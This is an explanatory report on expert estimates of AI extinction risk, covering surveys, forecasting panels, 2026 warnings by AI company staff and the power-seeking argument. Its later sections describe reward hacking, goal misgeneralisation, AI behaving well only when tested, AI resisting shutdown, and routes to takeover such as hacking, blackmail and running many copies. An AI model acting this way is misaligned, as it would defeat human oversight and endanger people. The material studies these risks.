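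AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that it asks about several topics in more than one way and reports how much the wording changes the answers. It also looked up details of people who had not responded, to compare them with those who had, and found that most groups had responded at similar rates, though people with the same job and country can still disagree about extinction.

As the critics say, asking directly about extinction probably makes people take it more seriously than they otherwise would, but the wording can't account for the whole result. The question about five long-run outcomes mentioned extinction only as an example of the worst one, and the median estimate for that outcome was also 5%.

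### Forecasters, professors and safety specialists

The answers depend heavily on who is asked. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) compares its results with those of a forecasting tournament that Karger and colleagues held in 2022. The tournament's participants included 88 "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting political and economic events, and specialists in AI and other threats. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

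| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00–4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10% |
| General existential-risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9–14% |

The AI experts' median estimate was about eight times the superforecasters', which doesn't show whose judgement is better. The tournament question covered only extinction by a set date, so all participants had reason to give lower numbers than respondents to the Grace survey. No group's median was close to 50%.

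People who work on these risks full time give much higher numbers. In February 2026 the organisers of a small invitation-only summit on existential risk surveyed its attendees, and 59 of them agreed to share their answers publicly. The median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, the mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

The survey question covered every cause, including nuclear war and engineered diseases, so the answers don't measure the risk from AI alone. People also mostly choose this career because they already believe the danger is great, so the survey would include few who think it is small. Even so, only about a quarter of the 59 respondents put the probability at 50% or higher. Several distinguished between extinction and permanent disempowerment. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent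 disempowerment, which that person thought might not make the future bad.

Other surveys collected by Grace and colleagues found less concern. In 2019, 524 AI researchers gave a median probability of 2% to extremely bad long-run outcomes from human-level AI. In 2022, 36% of 327 researchers who work on language agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, and 64% disagreed. Agreeing only required thinking such a catastrophe plausible, so the 64% who disagreed show substantial doubt. In 2023, 72% of 216 computer science professors were somewhat or extremely optimistic about where AI would end up, while 17% were pessimistic.

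A more recent chart in Scribner (2026), *Here's how AI could kill us all*, shows 272 experts' estimates of the chance of "catastrophic harm" between 2025 and 2030 if AI development continues on its current path. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland collected the estimates. The chance was highest for dangerous AI capabilities, at 21.5%, just above cyberattacks and weapons at 21%, and lowest for false information, at 12.8%. These are estimates of catastrophic harm of some kind within five years, not extinction, so they are not comparable with the figures above.

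### From the 2023 statement to the resignations of 2026

The public warnings have become more specific over time. The one-sentence statement organised by the Center for AI Safety in 2023 gave no probability or date, so a person could sign it while thinking extinction very unlikely. Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, signed it. In August 2026 she told Fortune (2026) that her own estimate of the probability was "not zero" and that anything beyond that would be guessing.

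On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its signatories include Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that more than 1,200 people had signed by the next day. The signatories wrote that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that there was "a real risk" of progress accelerating beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI progress.

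The statement opens with the hope of a dramatically better future and does not use the word "extinction". Some signatories went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a deadly race and wrote that the world must slow it down to survive. But the 1,171 signatories agreed only that the option to slow down should exist, so they should not all be counted as predicting the end of humanity.

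Jacob Coxon's resignation brought extinction back to the centre of the debate. Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on September 8 that he was leaving Anthropic because the companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety, according to Fortune (2026). In a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. He was describing what his colleagues considered possible, and he gave no probability. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he called the word "doom" "kind of silly". He also thought that people at the companies could be too paranoid about their rivals and China, and that this helped them justify pushing ahead.

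Two senior colleagues backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He considers the risk from current models low and is worried about superintelligence that arises through recursive self-improvement, an important qualification that TechSpot reported but many headlines left out. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising advanced AI, gave no number but wrote that extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" could happen in the next few years.

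Later that month, Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, released video testimonies by current and former employees of the companies. In one of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to human extinction, and called that "ridiculously high". The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* gives no time limit for Nanda's figure, so his claim as reported is weaker than Hubinger's.

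Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and was chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, also took part. The news report doesn't give a probability from him, only his judgement that the risk is "ramping up pretty fast". He disagrees with the companies mainly about what to do. They tend to say that slowing down works only if everyone agrees to it, which Irving thinks is an exaggeration. In an interview published by Reed, he suggested that agreement among fewer than ten people, mostly company chiefs and national leaders, could be enough.

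Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI on human feedback, issued a warning in September on joining OpenAI's board. He expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, and then "most people could die", as quoted in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Because this warning is conditional, it can sound more certain than it is. Someone who was 90% sure that control would be lost under those conditions, but saw only a 20% chance of them arising, would put the risk of losing control this way at 18%.

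Christiano also saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. By November he was more emphatic. Forbes Australia reported him saying at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". At the same event, Hinton said that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control.

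| Person | Outcome | Time span or condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | "doom" | not stated | 99.99% |
| Dario Amodei | things go "really, really badly" | not stated | 25% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | human extinction | 30 years, when he gave the figure in 2024 | 10–20% |
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans | the next decade | more than 10% |
| Neel Nanda | human extinction | not stated | at least 10% |
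| Paul Christiano, September 2026 | permanent loss of control | if superintelligence comes without more robust alignment | he expects it |
| Paul Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | three years | "high risk" |
| Lila Ibrahim | human extinction | not stated | "not zero" |
| Yann LeCun | "doom" | not stated | far less likely than a nuclear holocaust |

The rows describe different events, so they can't be used to rank these people from most to least worried. An AI takeover need not kill everyone. If a takeover had a one in four chance of ending in extinction, a 40% risk of takeover would mean a 10% risk of extinction by that route, and a person who gave the 40% figure for takeover would agree with one who gave the 10% figure for extinction. Scribner makes a similar point about "p(doom)", the insiders' shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Some people use it to mean only extinction,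 while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. Amodei's "really, really badly" could cover any of these.

Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, is the only person in the table who gives a number above 50%. Hinton told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who estimates such probabilities, himself included, "is really just making a wild guess".

### Experts who reject the prediction

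Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning. He has reached a very different conclusion from Hinton about the danger. LeCun, who now runs the company AMI Labs, agrees with Hinton that any estimate of the probability is a wild guess, but considers an AI catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear one. He has long argued that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and that language models lack the understanding of the physical world that a really capable system would need.

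Many AI researchers share LeCun's doubt that current methods will lead to anything so powerful. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the AAAI in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, broadly meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. If they are right, scaling is also unlikely to lead to the superintelligence that worries Hubinger. The survey predates the mathematical results and long-running agents of 2026, so some respondents may answer differently today. In the London survey, 51% of researchers considered artificial general intelligence inevitable and 24% did not. Among those who did, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry and 2% named hype. Among those who did not, the figures were 1% and 10%. Much of the disagreement about extinction may therefore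 be about how capable AI will become.

Others accept that AI will be very capable but don't expect such a disaster. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will spread through society slowly enough for people to adapt, as they did to electricity.

The computer scientist Cal Newport was unimpressed by the statements from Anthropic. He recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement, which did not happen. This is a fair reason not to accept a warning just because an insider gives it. It is a weaker objection to Hubinger, who gave a probability over ten years and did not claim certainty.

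Some critics suspect a commercial motive. Companies that describe their products as dangerously powerful may attract investors or encourage regulation that keeps out smaller competitors. Hubinger's post appeared weeks before a planned stock market flotation that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Axios replies that influential researchers had been giving similar estimates for years. A commercial motive is also less plausible for Coxon, who gave up his Anthropic shares to leave, and for academics who answered an anonymous questionnaire in 2023 and were not promoting a flotation.

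### Is there a consensus?

The figures suggest that many AI researchers see a real risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment, but not that AI experts expect civilisation to be destroyed. Every large survey suggests that researchers generally do not expect this, and even at the summit of safety specialists, only a minority thought it at least as likely as not.

The weaker statement is still alarming. Axios compares a 10% estimate to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Passengers would expect to land safely, but hardly any would board. Much of the confusion in the public debate comes from assuming that experts who don't expect a catastrophe aren't worried about one, or that those who are worried expect it.

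Opinion may also have changed since the two largest surveys, which date from 2023 and mid-2024, before reasoning models. The starkest warnings come from 2026 and from people inside the companies. Marks wrote that the more senior an AI company's employees are, the more concerned they tend to be, whereas Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference among published researchers in 2023. Both could be true if senior staff at the companies have seen something in the newest models that worries them, or if people who were already worried were more likely to join those companies and rise in them. In the London survey, however, researchers who worked in firms were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI.

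## How much weight do these predictions deserve?

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do deserve real weight, because people can check them against what happened. Over the past 18 months most of them were too low. Estimates of the chance of extinction deserve much less. They show that many informed people can't rule it out, but nobody has a record of predicting such events, and the answers depend heavily on who is asked and how the question is worded.

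Doubts about expert forecasts are older than this debate. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls that in the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed how fundamentally respected analysts disagreed about the course of the cold war. Tetlock then collected forecasts with dates attached and scored them, and that work later identified the superforecasters. This kind of scoring needs many questions that are answered soon.

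### What a probability of extinction can mean

If a forecaster gives a 5% chance of rain on 100 different days, it should rain on about five of them. Extinction has no such frequency, so a probability for it can only describe how confident a person is. Someone who puts it at 5% thinks it is as likely as drawing the one red ball from a bag of 20.

Other people can still find fault with that number. It may be inconsistent with the person's other answers, as when respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey rated extinction from losing control of AI as more likely than extinction from AI in general. It may rest on an assumption that turns out to be false, such as how long AI will take to reach some ability. It may also change when the question is reworded without changing its meaning.

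Waiting to see what happens provides little evidence about which forecasts of extinction to trust, and no one would survive an extinction to learn from it. Suppose one expert puts the chance of extinction in the next decade at 10% and another at 1%. If the decade passes safely, the first expert had given that outcome a 90% chance and the second 99%. A person who had trusted both equally should now favour the second by 52% to 48%. It would take more than 30 safe decades to favour the second by 20 to 1.

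Forecasts of smaller disasters offer a partial test of these predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, and in May and June 2026 it asked them about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance of one by 2050 at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the public at 35%. Forecasts about cybercrime can be checked much sooner. Victims reported losses of nearly $21 billion to the FBI in 2025, and the median expert expected $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid.

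It's unclear how far success on such questions would carry over to predicting extinction. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. Researchers don't yet know how quickly that skill declines on less traditional questions, such as what would happen if a certain party won. Estimates of extinction risk usually depend on a long chain of such conditions.

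### Most capability forecasts were too low

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. In the table, FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a test of competitive programming.

| Question | Who made the forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
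| Score on FrontierMath | Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| AI solves an open problem like the Millennium problems | median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
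| Share of work tasks done with AI help | most forecasters | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd's own test-score forecasts were higher than most people's but still far too low. He gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium-type problem by the end of 2027. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that AI experts did somewhat better, and that company leaders were usually a little too optimistic. Things they promised within six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months.

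A scorecard of famous predictions gives the opposite impression. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of its 11 forecasts and judged only one correct, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The other four predicted faster progress than occurred, including Hinton's forecast about radiologists and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. This is compatible with Todd's result because the site picks the boldest predictions, whereas Todd looked mainly at surveys and panels, where the typical forecaster expected too little.

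Todd's misses are also less independent than they look. He says a main reason for them was that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. One wrong assumption like this can cause many misses, which are then weaker evidence of a permanent bias than the same number of separate mistakes would be. Not everything moved faster than expected, either. Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

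### What the 2026 panel expected, and what METR measured

A more recent test uses METR's time horizons. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the panel forecast the longest task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The record then was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

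To get from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December 31, the horizon would have to double about every 216 days, almost exactly the 212-day pace METR had measured up to early 2025. The experts' median therefore amounted to an extension of the old trend, even though progress had sped up more than a year earlier.

METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is for 50% success, so it isn't directly comparable. In METR's original study, the 50% horizon was generally about five times the 80% one, which would put the current 80% horizon at a little over five hours. The conversion is rough because the ratio comes from older models and the November tasks are harder. It still suggests that all three groups' forecasts were too low again, and that Todd's forecast of six hours was close.

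The panel's longer-term forecasts also look slow. The median expert gave even odds that AI would reach eight hours at 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. From the May result, even the old 212-day pace would reach that level around February 2027. Superforecasters expected slightly faster progress than experts on both this question and the end-of-year one, so Todd's ranking of the groups does not always hold.

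### Does an error about capability carry over to danger?

The panel's answers suggest that it does, up to a point. The institute asked for the probability of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. It asked once assuming that AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and once assuming that it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's answers.

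| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Suppose, for simplicity, that progress must be one or the other. A person who accepts these figures and gives rapid progress a 20% chance should put the risk by 2100 at $0.2 \times 10\% + 0.8 \times 2\% = 3.6\%$. If they raise the 20% to 60% because of what happened in the past two years, their estimate of the risk becomes 6.8%. It can't exceed 10%, however fast AI advances, unless they also change their estimate of how dangerous such AI would be.

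Forecasters on both sides agreed that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective rules before a catastrophe could kill so many people.

The forecast for rapid progress is easy to misread. The institute asked experts to predict what share of panellists would say in 2030 that AI most closely resembled the rapid scenario, and the average answer was 23%. An expert could give that answer while being sure that rapid progress won't happen, by expecting 23% of colleagues to judge otherwise. The institute's report at first presented the figure as an ordinary probability. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, it corrected the wording after criticism in which a blogger called titotal played an important part.

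This is a reason to distrust very low estimates from people who expected slow progress. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction by 2100 dates from 2022, and if it relied on AI staying weak for decades, it needs revising. The superforecasters in the new panel have already raised their expectations of AI's impact by 2040. In nine months, their typical comparison rose from a "technology of the decade", like credit cards, to a "technology of the century", like electricity.

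But someone who correctly forecast AI's capabilities may still overestimate its danger. Someone in 1900 could have predicted that aircraft would cross oceans without knowing how often they would crash. Experts on the panel think a major AI-driven disaster is much more likely than the public does, yet 57.5% of them expect AI's effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive, compared with 42% of the public.

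### Criticism of the extinction surveys

About 85% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues invited did not answer the survey. Among those who answered and were asked about AI advances in general, 47% put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more. Among everyone invited, that share would be about 7% if all the non-respondents would have given a lower chance, and 92% if they would all have said 10% or more. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey's accuracy depends on non-respondents having similar views to respondents.

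Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, doubts that the survey's respondents are representative. She ignored her own invitation, and told Scientific American that such surveys may attract junior people, who get less email, and people who are keen to be heard. She also objected that the organisers left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. Grace and colleagues had tried to reach a broader group by inviting more people and adding conferences. They found similar response rates across most groups, which is some reassurance, but people who are keen to be heard could still be overrepresented.

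Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction, what it would be able to do or when. Two people who both answer 5% may be imagining different events, decades apart, which is a good reason not to read much into the difference between 5% and 10%. Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take part, doubts that most respondents analyse the risks carefully and would prefer to fund research that examines each danger in detail.

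Critics also point out that AI Impacts, which ran the survey, has received funding from organisations that promote effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Grace replied that her colleagues hold more varied views than people think, and that she has written at length on the arguments against extinction. She thinks at least one survey should ask about the subject, without displacing research on other harms. In December 2024 AI Impacts also published a reanalysis of the results with open code, so outsiders can check the calculations, but the opinions of people who didn't reply to the survey are still unknown.

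The order of questions can matter as well as their wording. YouGov, a polling company, explained that two 2023 polls on AI and human extinction differed largely in the questions people had answered first. One had already raised the possibility of AI becoming more intelligent than humans, while the other listed AI alongside eight other possible causes of extinction. Someone who has just imagined superhuman AI may well find it easier to believe that AI could cause human extinction.

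### Do people who know the arguments worry more?

If most researchers have never studied the case for danger, their low estimates should count for less. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people with training or experience in AI how well they knew certain ideas. One was "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Among the respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (Field's abstract gives a more striking figure, that only 21% had heard of it, but this doesn't fit his own table, in which 37% knew at least a little about it.)

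The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.3 on the statement that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, while academics averaged 2.9. Learning the arguments may make people worry, but people who already worry may also be more likely to read them. Safety researchers were themselves slightly less familiar than others with some standard machine-learning methods.

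Field's sample is small. He emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% replied. Only around ten were safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship programme he belonged to. Even so, his results undermine the idea of two hostile camps. 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

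*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a poll at Harvard University that tested what happens when people hear the arguments. Kestin and Soares questioned the audience before and after a talk on March 11, 2026, and could match the answers of 89 people. Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes, and Kestin then put counterarguments to him for about 35 more. The question was almost the same as Grace and colleagues', except that people had to assume AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

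| Familiarity beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The audience's median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but it had started far above the researchers' 5%. People who choose to attend a talk about a book with that title are not typical. Before the talk, 93% of them agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey.

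Newcomers should change their minds if they hear a good argument for the first time, so the shift in their estimates is not in itself a sign of bias. But their estimates would also shift if they felt pressure to agree with the speaker, and anonymous answers reduce that pressure without removing it. There was no comparison group that heard a sceptic instead. Those who knew little beforehand also gained the most confidence in their answers, after about an hour on the subject. People who knew more about the arguments did not start with higher estimates, contrary to what Field's survey would suggest. Estimates that can shift by 12 points in an evening are a poor basis for precise claims.

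### What employees of AI companies know, and what they stand to gain

*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic grew out of the fear that AI could end humanity and is now a public company worth $1 trillion. An employee with shares gains if investors believe AI will soon be very powerful, and may lose if customers or regulators decide it is too dangerous to sell. The simplest commercial bias would therefore be to exaggerate what AI can do and play down its dangers. Warnings of extinction can still serve as advertising, but a company's reassurances need at least as much scrutiny.

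Social pressure is harder to measure. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes a Washington Post account of how Amodei leads the company through essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks, which have created a "constellation of beliefs". Axios reported in August that job candidates face a blunt question about money, because Amodei worries that people are joining for the wrong reasons. The question may screen out opportunists, but it probably also leaves a staff who think more alike. Employees' opinions are not fully independent when they have all read the same memos.

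Staff at AI companies have experience that outsiders lack. For *The AI expectations gap* (2026), Sacher, Cotter and colleagues asked Anthropic staff and US adults mostly the same questions in August 2026. Of the staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of the staff expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. A Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample sizes as 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, and says the two groups had similar views of what AI can do today.

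The difference between staff and the public seems to come from how much AI already helps them. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of staff and 26% of other adults said it cuts some tasks to a quarter of the time or less. Both groups saw nearly the same link between AI doing more of their own work and higher unemployment, so they don't appear to disagree about how the economy works. When the researchers fed each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model, the median forecast for US growth in 2030 was 17.1% for staff and 5.4% for the public.

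Staff may be seeing what others will see later, and Todd's finding that company leaders' forecasts were among the most accurate supports this. But much of their work is programming, where AI is unusually strong, so they may also be generalising from the most favourable case. Their advantage is greatest in judging how fast AI is improving. Like everyone else, they have not been able to study a much more capable system, so their warnings about whether people could control one deserve only as much weight as the arguments behind them.

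## Why might highly capable AI escape human control?

Highly capable AI might escape human control if developers build systems that can plan, training gives some of those systems the wrong aims, and people stand in the way of those aims. This could happen even if nobody set out to make the AI hostile. The argument is strong enough to treat loss of control as a serious risk, but it does not show that disaster is nearly certain. Its weakest claims are that the aims would be bad enough to make an AI try to take power from everyone, and that it would succeed.

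Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set out the best-known step-by-step version of this argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). The paper considers AI systems that outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to work out what they would gain from power over people.

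Developers have a reason to build AI agents that can plan a whole project, since these are more useful than agents that need instructions at every step. But Carlsmith acknowledges that collections of narrow, specialised programs might do most of the work just as well.

### When a high score hides the wrong aim

A training score is only a stand-in for what the designer wants, so a system may find a way to score highly without doing the intended task. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a system that was supposed to learn to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, but was rewarded for the height of the red brick's top at the moment of release.

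Suppose each brick is 1 cm high and 3 cm long. Stacking the red brick on the blue one puts its top at 2 cm, but standing it on end puts its top at 3 cm. The training algorithm receives only the height, so it reinforces standing the brick on end. The real system learned to do this, then let the brick fall over. In another case, the reward depended on how few dry tomato plants the agent could see, and the agent learned to put a bucket over its head.

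A designer who notices such a trick can change the reward. The problem is harder to fix when the reward is correct but several different aims would earn it. One agent learned to open chests with keys. When researchers put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. During training, collecting keys and opening chests had required nearly the same behaviour, so either aim would have earned a similar score. This is called goal misgeneralisation, and it means good behaviour in training is incomplete evidence of what a system will do elsewhere. A system that understood it was being tested might also behave well for that reason alone.

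Thorstad accepts that errors like these will happen but doubts that they will be large enough to matter. An AI that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned but would threaten nobody. An AI would be dangerous if it gave far too little weight to what happens to people, or so much weight to something else that nothing outweighed it. None of the known examples of misgeneralisation comes close to that, and many involve very simple systems.

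### Why different aims can call for the same steps

An AI built to prove theorems and one built to run hotels could both do more with extra money and computers, and neither could finish its work if someone switched it off. Either could therefore resist being switched off without any fear of death. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) predicted that advanced AI of any design would tend to improve itself, protect its goals from being changed, protect itself from harm and acquire resources "unless explicitly counteracted". The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this into instrumental convergence, the idea that some means are useful for so many ends that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

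Several researchers have tried to prove this mathematically, including Benson-Tilsen and Soares in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. Most later proofs build on a 2021 model by Alexander Turner and colleagues. To illustrate the idea, suppose an agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among nine others. If every ranking of the ten states is equally likely, shutdown comes first in only a tenth of the rankings, and the rest favour staying on. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that at least as many ways of assigning rewards favour the choice that keeps more options open as favour the alternative.

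Thorstad replies with a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with, say, 91 harmless ones. In each, the agent counts sheep in a different way and can never leave. By the same reasoning, 91 rankings out of 100 now favour going to Dreamland. If that reasoning is right, developers have an easy way to make AI safe. If instead a sensible agent would see that all 91 states are much the same, counting states is not a good guide to what an agent would do.

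A simpler problem is that the theorem describes all possible goals, while the danger depends on the goals that training produces. Training does not pick goals at random, and developers can reward a system for accepting shutdown.

An AI may not seize power even if power would be useful to it. Thorstad notes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He therefore separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power would be useful to many agents, that many agents would seek it, and that they would seek enough of it to disempower humanity. Only the third implies catastrophe, and it needs much more support than the others. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, similarly present dangerous power-seeking as something to expect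 under certain assumptions, not as a consequence of intelligence alone.

This seems right, but it is only partly reassuring. People get their scruples from evolution and upbringing, whereas an AI would have to get them from the same training that may have gone wrong.

### How an AI could prevail, and why a company might release it anyway

Carlsmith lists many ways for an AI to gain power. It could hack computers, pay or blackmail people to act for it, influence politics, develop new technology or coordinate large numbers of copies of itself. Some routes are peaceful, such as selling services that people come to depend on.

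AI has an advantage over people because software can be copied. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on this danger for more than two decades, points out in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) that training a model takes far more computing power than running it. A company that has just trained a powerful model therefore already has the hardware to run a great many copies. MIRI also argues that AI has several other advantages, including speed and mathematical ability, and that any one of them could be enough for it to overtake us.

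A company that doubts whether its model is safe still has an incentive to release it, because holding it back would mean losing customers to less careful rivals, while most of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people. The risk that someone releases a dangerous model also grows with the number of companies that have one. If ten companies each have a dangerous model and each independently has a 90% chance of holding it back, the chance that all ten do so is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%.

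Joe Carlsmith, who made the six-step argument, moved to Anthropic, one of these companies, in November 2025. He wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that the benefits of superintelligence do not currently justify the risk of building it, and that the only viable justification is that someone else might build it anyway. He thinks this applies to Anthropic as much as to its competitors. If every developer reasons this way, they may all build something that none of them would have built if the others had held back.

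### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith put a probability on each step of the argument, assuming each time that all the earlier steps had happened.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build the systems described above | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
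| 4. Some of those in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He rounded the result to 5%, then raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. His 2025 essay gave a "double-digit" probability that the technology would destroy humanity's entire future, but did not repeat the 2070 deadline. He never claimed much precision, and the result ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he tried optimistic and pessimistic values for the steps.

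The first step looks much more likely now than it did in 2021. AI has since solved mathematical problems that the best specialists could not, and agents can carry out long plans. The third step is harder to judge. The next table varies these two steps and keeps the other four fixed.

| Step 3: safe systems are much harder to build | With step 1 at 65% | With step 1 at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
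| 40% | 5.1% | 7.5% |
| 80% | 10.3% | 15.0% |

Faster progress in AI adds a few percentage points. The result varies eightfold depending on how hard a person thinks it is to make AI safe. But even someone who is certain of step 3 and gives step 1 a 95% chance gets only about 19%. A person would also have to expect governments and companies to fail to stop the damage in steps 4 and 5 to reach a much higher figure.

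Most of these steps are empirical, so observations could in principle settle them. Tests can show what AI systems can do, and markets show what companies have an incentive to build. Experiments can measure how often training produces unintended aims, though today's systems may be a poor guide to much more capable ones. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) adds another testable condition, that some systems will know that they are AI and whether they are still in training. Step 5 is also empirical, but only the catastrophe itself would be conclusive evidence for it.

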